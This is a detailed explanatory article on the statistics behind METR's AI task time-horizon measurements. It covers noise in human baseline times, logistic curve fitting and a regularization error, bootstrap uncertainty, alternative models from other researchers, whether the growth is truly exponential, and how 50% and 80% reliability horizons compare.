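The fitted curve implies that adding as much noise as the data already contain would lengthen Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.57. Removing the existing noise should therefore shorten the horizon by the same factor, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a cut of 36%. Three other shapes of success curve gave corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. With only the private tasks and the standard curve, the corrected horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes. The horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5 changed little.

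METR warned against relying on these numbers. When it repeatedly added the same amount of noise, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%. Overall, METR judged that correcting for noise might shorten the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% was possible. The 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%, because noise tends to bias them downwards.

The correction also depends on how the noise is distributed. METR assumed a log-normal distribution and found that it fitted reasonably well. In a forum comment, Korenblit analysed the raw timings and found that very large deviations, especially on the slow side, were more common than a log-normal distribution implies, and that a distribution with heavier tails fitted better. This is another reason to treat 36% as a rough figure, though it doesn't by itself show whether METR's correction is too large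 or too small.

Even a cut of that size would be modest compared with the pace of growth. At the TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days, horizons would make up for it in about 85 days. The cut would matter more for measuring whether progress sped up between late 2025 and early 2026, because the correction mainly affects models from the end of that period.

### What the errors do to the trend

METR's published confidence intervals treat every human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) recalculated the horizons without that assumption. It included the uncertainty from having few attempts per task, from failed attempts and from tasks with only estimated times, and carried that uncertainty through to the trend.

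Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, but including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by only 14%. The increase was small because METR's limited number of tasks had already made the intervals wide, and because independent errors in the human times partly cancel out.

Errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If METR's baseliners as a group are much faster or slower than the people a reader has in mind, the horizons could be wrong by that much, though the doubling time would hardly change.

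Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, which confirms the direction of the bias that Kwa and colleagues had described. For the strongest models, this increase roughly offsets METR's noise correction, but the two can't simply be added because they come from different methods and METR's correction hardly affects older models.

ErnestScribbler raised the concern that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, but could not test this and asked METR for the data. If so, the harder tasks were finished faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have finished them, and METR's estimates for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks. With equally skilled baseliners on all tasks, the newest models would have longer time horizons and the doubling time would be shorter.

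### Witkin's objections

Witkin thinks the human times are so flawed that researchers should abandon METR's graph. He also criticises the tasks as unrealistic, but considers the human times the more serious problem.

Witkin objects first to who METR timed and how few people it used. METR recruited these engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. About 140 people provided baselines for HCAST, and Witkin calculates that METR had around three successful timings per task, often with the same person timed on several tasks. He argues that nobody can generalise from such a group to all software engineers, let alone to "humans", the word METR used in publicising the result.

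Witkin is right about the word. METR's results page now describes the baseliners in detail and warns that the times depend on how much context people have. But the small number of timings is less of a problem than he believes. He correctly observed that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times, and he predicted that intervals for those times would be enormous. They are wide for any single task, but ErnestScribbler's 14% shows that this adds little to the uncertainty in a model's horizon. The recruitment is harder to defend, because no statistical analysis of METR's sample can show how a different group would have performed.

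Witkin finds it bizarre to pay people by the hour in a study of how long they take, since slower workers earn more. Only the fastest person received the speed bonus, so he thinks an average contractor still had reason to go slowly. That incentive is weaker if contractors had other tasks waiting, because they would earn the same hourly wage on the next task and could win another bonus for completing it. Kwa and colleagues thought the scheme encouraged people to rush or give up. But people who gave up don't count towards the human time, so their haste wouldn't offset any slow work by those who succeeded.

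He also relies on METR's own evidence about context, including the time people spent reading instructions and how much faster the maintainers worked. He concludes from this that the human times are almost certainly too long, perhaps by a lot. METR agrees that they are too long, at least compared with those of professionals who know the project.

METR usually responds that the trend would hold even if every horizon were ten times too long. Witkin replies that the error may differ between short and long tasks. Specialists couldn't do the short tasks much faster, but they might do a long one in a fraction of the listed time. If METR used specialists as baseliners, the gap between completion times for its short and long tasks would shrink, and so would the apparent growth in horizons from old models to new ones.

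This is Witkin's most important argument, because an error of that kind would change the doubling time, but there is little evidence for it. In METR's comparison with its maintainers and its check on SWE-bench Verified, the gap was largest on the shortest tasks, the opposite of what he expects. Leaving out failed attempts also makes long tasks look too short. Kwa and colleagues tried using only the fastest baseline for each task, only the slowest, and only baseliners whose ability they trusted, and reported that their results were largely robust. Those tests used the same pool of people, so they can't rule out that outside specialists would be much faster on long tasks.

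METR had not commented on the essay by the time Transformer published it. One reader suggested that Witkin write down his prediction that people with different incentives would finish the tasks faster, and ask METR or another group to test it. The test would be relevant to the trend if it showed whether people's times fell by a larger factor on long tasks than on short ones.

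## From success rates to a time horizon

An agent's success rates vary widely even among tasks of the same length, so its time horizon depends on the curve METR fits to those rates.

### The logistic curve

METR predicts an agent's chance of success on a task, p, with this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here, t is the task's human time, and METR estimates h and β for each agent. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, and the slope β sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability and gives the curve its S shape.

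If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the difference between log h and log t is zero. The logistic function of zero is one half, so the predicted chance of success is 50% whatever the slope.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With natural logarithms, it becomes:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is a third as long as the horizon, so the odds of success are 3^0.6, or about 1.93 to 1, which is a 66% chance. Each doubling of a task's length divides the odds by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, so the agent has about a 40% chance of succeeding on a 24-hour task.

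METR gets the 80% horizon from the same curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and solving for the task length gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

This agent's 80% horizon is about 71 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. With a slope of 1, it would be three hours, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 is a similar real case. Its 50% horizon was 12 hours, and METR's figures from March 2026 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian write the same curve with base-2 logarithms, which changes a slope of 0.6 to about 0.42 without changing any prediction.

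Kwa and colleagues adapted the formula from item-response theory, the statistical methods that psychologists use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In the standard method, a question is difficult if able people get it wrong. METR instead sets a task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of its human time, so an agent's ability is expressed in hours. Setting difficulty in advance also lets METR calculate each agent's horizon separately, so testing a new model doesn't change the horizons of old ones. METR uses one slope per agent rather than the standard one per question, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate because it has far more tasks than agents.

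The drawback is that the formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on a forum, argued that METR's horizons therefore describe tasks of typical difficulty for their length. METR researchers replied that they fit the curve to every run at a given length, on both easy and hard tasks, so it comes closer to the chance of success on a randomly chosen task. The reanalysis's author withdrew the original claim but doubted that the curve measures exactly that either. The dispute matters little for the 50% horizon, which is the same under both definitions in the reanalysis, but the 80% horizons differ a great deal.

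### Fitting the curve

METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For each task, it calculates:

w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

S is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, p is the formula's prediction and w is the task's weight. METR adds up the results for all tasks and searches for the h and β that give the highest total.

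Each task's result is highest when the prediction equals the observed success rate, S. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, S is 0.75, and the best result for a task with a weight of one is −0.56. A prediction of 66% gives −0.58, which is almost as good, while an overconfident prediction of 95% gives −0.79. Because S is a rate, a task counts the same whether the agent attempted it six times or eight.

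Each task in a family of n tasks has a weight of 1/√n. A task that is alone in its family has a weight of 1. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR's task families range from one to 20 tasks, and results within a family tend to be correlated, so equal weights would let a few large families dominate the horizon. Weighting each task by 1/n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, would count each family as a single task, even though its members differ in length and difficulty. Weighting by 1/√n is a compromise between the two. The choice has little effect, since METR found that dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

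The calculation also treats every run as independent once the task's length is known. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong". An agent that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again than to fail another task of the same length. They add that this doesn't necessarily make the success curves wrong. But uncertainty intervals calculated directly from this formula would be much too narrow, since eight runs on one task carry less information than eight runs on different tasks.

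### Failures on very short tasks

Maximum likelihood penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the formula predicts a 50% chance of success and the agent fails, the failure takes 0.69 off the total. If the formula predicts 99.9%, the same failure takes off 6.9, ten times as much.

For the shortest tasks in the suite, the logistic curve gives strong agents a chance of success very close to 100%, but even strong agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. According to METR, a 90% success rate on tasks with a predicted rate of 99.9% can substantially change the fit. A flatter curve remedies this by making less confident predictions about short tasks.

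METR tested how much this matters for Claude Opus 4.6. It marked every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, left the other data unchanged and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

So a record strictly better than the real one gave the model a shorter 50% horizon. The table shows why by comparing the 12-hour curve from the earlier example with a steeper one that has a 9-hour horizon and a slope of 0.92, which is roughly what METR's altered results imply.

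| Human time | Predicted success, 12-hour horizon, slope 0.6 | Predicted success, 9-hour horizon, slope 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

The curves nearly agree on four-hour tasks and cross at a little over five hours, where both predict a 62% success rate. Beyond that, the flatter curve stays higher and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Results on very long tasks could show which curve is right, but TH1.1 has few such tasks and none over 30 hours. Failures on tasks of a few minutes therefore help determine what the formula predicts for day-long tasks.

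Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. The failures that matter are probably on short HCAST tasks, because METR found that removing SWAA changes horizons by less than 10%. Kwa and colleagues had noticed in 2025 that success rates drop abruptly between SWAA and HCAST tasks, which a smooth curve can't reproduce.

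METR removed real failures to get the nine-hour figure, so it isn't the model's true horizon. But those failures are weak evidence about day-long work, and including them adds three hours to the estimate, which is a defect of the method.

### How METR calculates the uncertainty

If METR had written a different set of tasks, or run the agents on another day, it would have measured somewhat different horizons. It can't afford to write hundreds of new suites to see how different. Instead it uses a bootstrap, which builds imitation suites out of the real one:

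1. METR draws task families at random until it has as many as the real suite. It can draw the same family again, so some families appear several times and others not at all.
2. Within each family it has drawn, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. For each of those tasks, it draws from the agent's runs in the same way.
4. It recalculates the weights, fits the curve to the imitation results and records the horizon.
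5. It repeats all this many times, 10,000 in the 2025 paper, and puts the horizons in order. The 95% confidence interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

Statisticians call this a hierarchical bootstrap because it draws at several levels. Drawing families first matters for the same reason as the weights. With 79 families, a typical imitation suite is missing more than a third of them, so the results show what would have happened if METR had never thought of, say, its crossword tasks. If METR drew individual tasks instead, a large family would almost never disappear, and the intervals would be too narrow.

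The intervals account for luck in which tasks METR wrote and how the runs turned out, but not for anything that stays the same in every imitation suite. Every imitation suite uses the same listed human times, however doubtful, the same scaffold and a logistic curve, and none can include a kind of task that the real suite lacks. The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. METR reported with TH1.1 that it had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. However, ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals only a little.

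METR found that other reasonable ways to analyse the data generally give horizons within its published intervals. This is only mildly reassuring because the intervals are so wide. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so that upper limit depends entirely on the shape of the curve.

Intervals widen like this as models approach the end of a suite. To estimate a horizon precisely, METR needs both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. The suite had plenty of both for GPT-4, but few long tasks that Opus 4.6 still failed. If an imitation suite omits several of those, the curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. The interval is therefore lopsided, with an upper bound 5.5 times the estimate and a lower bound less than half the estimate.

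A flat curve makes this worse. With a slope of 0.6, an agent that succeeds at 60% of tasks of a certain length has a horizon almost twice as long as one that succeeds at 50% of them. With a slope of 0.92, its horizon would be only about 1.5 times as long. When the suite has only a few dozen long tasks, a handful of them can easily change the success rate by ten percentage points.

Adding long tasks narrows the interval. The ones that METR added in TH1.1 lowered the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But models soon became too capable for even the expanded set of tasks to measure precisely. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the day it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

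The intervals are also a poor guide to the difference between two models. An easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon, so the errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated. If two models of similar strength take the same tests, METR may be able to compare them more precisely than it can measure either horizon. The published intervals don't show this, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. A proper comparison would estimate both models' horizons on each resampled suite and record their ratio.

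### The regularization mistake

For about a year, METR's code didn't find the maximum-likelihood curve. It included an extra term that penalised steep slopes, and maximised:

C × (weighted sum over tasks) − β²

METR had set C, which controls how much the results count relative to the penalty, to 10. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to stop a complicated formula from fitting chance patterns in a small data set. METR's formula has only two numbers to estimate for each agent, and its penalty pulled the slope towards zero. A slope of zero would mean an agent was as likely to complete a 30-hour task as a one-minute task. METR later conceded that there was no good reason to pull slopes towards zero, though pulling them towards their average might have made sense.

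The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, this lengthened the 50% horizon, just as failures on short tasks do. For weak models, it shortened the 50% horizon. Most tasks in the suite are longer than a weak model's horizon, so the results mainly fix the lower part of its curve, and a flatter curve through those points reaches 50% at a shorter length. The 50% horizons of models in the middle changed less. The 80% horizons were generally too short for all models.

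The penalty would also have made progress look slightly faster than it was, because it raised the horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest. Kwa and colleagues had tried penalties of different strengths in 2025 and found that the trend wasn't sensitive to them. At that time no model was near the limit of what the suite could measure. As the best models got closer to that limit, their horizons became more sensitive to choices like this one.

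METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026 by setting C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect. This was simpler than removing the penalty from the code. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The 80% horizons of earlier models changed more.

Opus 4.6 had been on METR's results page for 11 days. AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* (2026) puts the original estimate at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from six to nearly 98 hours. The correction lowered the estimate by about 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes, with the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra reported two days later.

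The new estimate is well inside the old interval, so the mistake was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already published. At the TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress. But bootstrapping could not have revealed the mistake, because METR refitted the curve with the same penalty every time. METR calculated its January 2026 results for TH1.1 before the correction, so the 320 minutes it gave for Opus 4.5 isn't directly comparable with the corrected 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Their ratio slightly understates how much the horizon grew between the two models.

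## What other statistical models find in the same data

METR publishes the results of its runs, so other people can fit their own curves to them. These alternative fits also show that time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. But they give different horizons for particular AI models, and some give reason to doubt that a doubling always represents the same amount of progress.

### Eleven alternatives to METR's curve

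METR's logistic curve lets failures on very short tasks affect its predictions for day-long ones. For METR's March 2026 note on uncertainty, Alexander Barry tried eleven ways around this:

- Three kept the logistic curve but changed its details. One gave every AI model the same slope. Another never predicted more than a 99.5% chance of success, because research suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. The third combined that ceiling with an allowance for repeated runs on one task having similar results.
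- Two used other shapes: a Cauchy curve, which expects many more failures on easy tasks, and a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study survival.
- Two used least squares, which penalises confident mistakes less than maximum likelihood does.
- Four assumed no formula. The simplest was a rolling average, the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of two. Estimates for other AI models generally varied less.

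Barry tested each method on results left out of the fitting, because a flexible curve can match the data closely just by fitting its noise. For every pairing of AI model and task family, such as GPT-5 and the hypothesis-testing tasks, he refitted the curve without that model's runs on that family, then compared its predictions with the omitted results. Leaving out one task at a time would have made the test too easy, because results on one crossword puzzle go a long way towards predicting results on the next.

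The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best. Barry came to it through METR's regularization mistake. He tried pulling the slopes towards their average instead of towards zero, and predictions kept improving the more strongly he did this, up to the limit where all the slopes are identical. AI models may differ in how quickly they fail as tasks get longer, but METR has too few tasks to measure those differences well, so estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

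METR's figures imply that the shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. After METR's correction for noise in the human times, the two curves give almost the same horizon, 7 hours 51 minutes and 7 hours 38 minutes. Eight hours is therefore probably a better estimate than 12, but the test couldn't settle this because several other methods, including METR's own, predicted nearly as well as the shared slope.

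In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) had in principle favoured a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, constrained so that success never rises with task length. METR hadn't used one because it wanted a method that was easy to understand, had too few tasks to estimate many more parameters, and needed about 300,000 fits to reproduce its results. When Barry tried a spline, it didn't perform better than the shared slope.

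### One flexible curve for every AI model

Nguyen and Fithian suspect that the spline did poorly because each AI model had its own. In October 2026 they published an analysis of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1, in which all the models share one spline. Their first statistical model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

As before, p is the chance of success and t is the task's human time. Each AI model has its own ability, α, but all models share the slope β and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty. In METR's curve, f(log t) is log t, so each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let f be nonlinear, as long as it never makes a longer task easier.

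Their second model uses item-response theory more fully. It estimates each task's difficulty as the sum of three parts: the difficulty that f predicts from its human time, an adjustment shared by its task family, and an adjustment for that task alone. A ten-minute task that nearly every AI model fails can therefore be rated very difficult. Nguyen and Fithian calculate the chance of success at a given task length by averaging over the range of difficulties among tasks of that length.

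The second model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs on a task to have the same result. If runs were independent, as METR's formula assumes, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI model on one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, so the second model gives extra runs on the same task less weight.

To test both models, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the fifth. They scored the predicted probabilities in two ways, and scored the 50% and 80% horizons directly by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. These four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, gave 12 comparisons. Barry's shared-slope curve beat METR's original on 11 of them, and both new models beat the shared-slope curve on all 12.

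Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, the uncertainty was too large to show that the new curves were better. For the strongest models, the new curves were almost the same as the shared-slope curve, so they give little further reason to revise recent horizons.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The new curves did better on GPT-4 and similar models because f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes.

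With the shared slope that METR's figures imply, an agent that succeeds on 50% of 30-minute tasks should succeed on about 87% of three-minute tasks. If the two kinds of task are almost equally hard, the real difference in success rates is much smaller, and an agent with a three-minute horizon needs only a little more ability to reach 30 minutes. Getting from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more ability, because difficulty rises steeply over that range. Both increases are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

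Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI model's chance of success at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. The lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks were close together. An AI model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at every task length. Some horizons in this range changed so much under the new statistical models that they fell outside METR's published 95% intervals.

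One possible cause is that baseliners spent a large share of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading instructions and working out how to submit answers. That makes a task longer without making it much harder for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian didn't test this explanation.

The same could happen with tasks longer than those in TH1.1, which may not continue the straight line. If difficulty levels off again at some length, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement in AI models. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons could stall while the models keep getting better.

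### Ability scores and METR's chart

Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models give each AI model an ability score that doesn't have to be converted into hours. When they rescaled the scores from their second model to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. The rescaled scores were visibly closer to METR's horizons than the second model's own horizon estimates were.

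This happens because an ability score depends on results from the whole suite. The flat stretch covers only part of the suite, so METR's straight line is accurate enough to estimate ability. The error comes when METR converts ability to hours, because it treats difficulty as rising steadily with task length, which is wrong between 2 and 30 minutes.

METR's chart is therefore a very good record of ability on METR's tasks, and the hours on its axis are approximate labels for that ability. Nguyen and Fithian go further and say that METR's estimates shouldn't be called time horizons at all if f isn't straight. That objection is reasonable for GPT-4's four-minute horizon but weaker for recent models, whose horizons lie where f is close to straight.

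### The shape of growth over time

Unlike Nguyen and Fithian's models, Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, from February 2026, includes release dates. It simultaneously fits a curve for how ability rises with release date and an item-response model in which tasks differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong AI models from weak ones.

If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. On that assumption, Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), the same as METR's 131 days. Two accelerating curves, a quadratic and a power law, fitted the data about equally well, but gave very different forecasts for 50% horizons:

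| Growth in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

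A fourth curve, in which ability levels off, also fitted well and almost never reached a one-month horizon. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding. METR similarly says that changing one assumption in that model, about how fast horizon growth speeds up, can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the earlier AI models badly. Moss added the older results and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, although the data now had a bend that no single smooth curve fitted easily. Moss also warned that all the intervals were too narrow, because the analysis treated human task times as exact.

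Moss's other main claim was that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated about 15 minutes, while Moss estimated under a minute. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. But a statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's.

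The statistician, who had calculated horizons using only timed tasks, suggested that the difference came from tasks whose human times are estimates. Moss's model counts errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, so it exaggerates how much tasks of the same length vary. Moss agreed that this could explain the shorter horizons, so the tenfold correction is probably much too large.

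### Why the growth is exponential

In *How to game the METR plot*, Shash42 tried to reproduce METR's trend using only each AI model's overall success rate, the lengths of the tasks and a fixed slope of 0.7, without any data on which tasks the model had solved. The trend was still exponential, and Shash42 suspected that the logistic formula made this almost inevitable.

A METR employee replied by fitting straight lines to the success rates instead, and still found exponential growth. Another reader got a similar trend with a method that assumes no particular curve. The employee attributed the exponential growth to METR's tasks being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, and to AI models' overall scores rising at a steady rate. If each additional 6% of the suite that a model completes means it can do tasks twice as long, a steady rise in score doubles the horizon at regular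 intervals.

The exponential trend therefore doesn't come from the formula, and it wouldn't have appeared if scores had stalled. But the same progress looks steady when measured in scores and exponential when measured in hours, which raises the question of which scale is right.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither is. Measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale with equal units, so that one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Unlike degrees Celsius, points on a test aren't equal units of what they measure. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better.

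Lewis compares METR's chart with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. The index has risen in roughly a straight line, while time horizons have curved sharply upwards. He considers the two charts essentially the same picture on different axes.

Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 719 minutes, up from 293 for Opus 4.5. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds that absurd, and suggests that horizons grow exponentially because a slightly harder problem can take a person several times longer. He might need weeks with the textbooks to answer a university mathematics exam question that a doctoral student could answer in minutes. Research on how long people take to answer test questions supports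 this. The times are roughly log-normal, and greater ability seems to divide them by a constant factor.

One of the original paper's authors had accepted much of this in an earlier exchange with Lewis. Getting groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving home, and each of those consists of smaller steps. If every level of complexity contains several tasks from the level below, the time a human needs grows exponentially with complexity. The author also saw no reason why an agent with twice the horizon should feel twice as good. Its user would step in half as often but spend longer each time, because the agent would have written more code and failed in more complicated ways. The author thought doubling the horizon might make people only about 1.2 times as fast on tasks much longer than the horizon.

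### What remains if the scale can stretch

Lewis is right that the chart can't show AI ability itself growing exponentially. But his Opus example isn't evidence against the trend in hours. Any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in its whole previous history, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete may really have more than doubled.

Several other claims also hold however the scale is stretched. The order of the AI models stays the same, and so does the date when a model first had a 50% chance of completing hour-long tasks. The trend can even be described without a scale of ability. With the shared slope implied by METR's figures, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by about 1.8. At the TH1.1 doubling time, if the best agent completes a task 10% of the time, the best agent 17 months later should complete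 it about 50% of the time.

In item-response models where all tasks have the same slope, ability scores do have equal units in this sense, because each unit multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. Lewis accepts this but objects that such a scale measures success on the test, not the ability people care about. On that scale, METR's data show fairly steady progress, the same trend that appears as exponential growth when time horizons are measured in hours.

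Claims that ability has accelerated are more open to challenge. METR's trend became steeper in 2024, around the time AI models had mastered the SWAA tasks and moved on to HCAST. Lewis suggests that combining the two kinds of test could have caused this. A SWAA task is a single step, while an HCAST task requires many. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 36% to 82%. Steady improvement could therefore look slow on SWAA and fast on HCAST.

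The ECI also accelerated in 2024, but Lewis thinks it may have the same problem, because many new benchmarks for multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time. He calls his evidence for this far from conclusive. If he is right, the effect would make progress before 2024 look too slow compared with later progress, but it wouldn't explain a further acceleration among AI models that had already mastered SWAA.

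Measuring ability in human time provides a fixed unit, which the ECI lacks. Epoch AI once gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it about 150, only because it changed the scale. METR can't redefine an hour, and anyone can test its figures by timing people on the tasks. Employers also pay for work by the hour. Lewis accepts that a model that can do tasks twice as long could plausibly be considered twice as productive, though he thinks the link to economic value is loose.

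One reader of the essay, whose full title is *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, commented that even temperature scales involve a choice. Scientists could have treated the step from 10 to 100 kelvin as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000. The reader thought a scale should be judged by how well it predicts the outcomes people care about. By that standard, the time humans take is a good scale for most of METR's task suite, but a poor one for tasks that take them between 2 and 30 minutes.

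## Reliability cutoffs of 50, 80 and 99 percent

The length of task an agent can do depends on how often it has to succeed. METR made 50% its main cutoff because that success rate is the easiest to estimate reliably, as Toby Ord explains in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Horizons at other cutoffs also depend on the slope of METR's logistic curve, so errors in the slope affect them directly.

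METR also reports an 80% horizon, because much useful work needs better than even odds of success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. The two horizons grew at almost the same pace, with the 50% horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, with a margin of error of about 40 days. Ord pointed out that at that pace, if the best agent completes a task half the time, the best agent two doublings later, or about 14 months, would complete it 80% of the time.

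### Do the two horizons still rise together?

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that quotes METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, gives both horizons for recent models:

| AI model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
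| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

In the five months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the 50% and 80% horizons grew by similar factors, 3.6 and 3.8 respectively. Opus 4.6 is the exception, with a 50% horizon almost 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5 but an 80% horizon only 1.4 times as long. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a longer 80% horizon than Opus 4.6, although its 50% horizon is little more than half as long.

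This is probably mostly noise in the slopes. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon runs from 27 minutes to nearly three hours, and failures on very short tasks had flattened its curve. Giving every AI model's curve the same slope fixes the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon at between five and six, so the two can't grow at different rates.

The gap may have widened over a longer period, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was about four, but that figure comes from the older suite and predates METR's correction of its regularization mistake. The ratio for Mythos Preview is also doubtful, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. On its results page, METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar, but the doubling times it published with TH1.1 are for the 50% horizon only.

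### What "half the time" means for a single task

A model can consistently complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail others of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only a third of the tasks near its horizon. If every run had had a 50% chance of success, eight runs would have had the same result on fewer than 1% of those tasks.

Across TH1.1, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time. That figure includes tasks far too easy or too hard for the agent, where matching outcomes are expected.

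This affects how someone should decide whether to delegate. Suppose an agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time. Its chance of success on an unfamiliar task is 50%. After one attempt, its chance of solving the same task on the next try is five in six if it succeeded and one in six if it failed. A user with a recurring job therefore learns more from one or two trial runs than from the published horizon. After several failures, the user should change the approach or do the job themselves.

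Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated how much shorter the horizon becomes when an agent must succeed on all four of its runs at a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites the result for TH1.1. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of meeting this requirement is, on average, 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary horizon. It would be seven or eight times shorter if tasks of the same length were all equally hard and success fell at the shared slope.

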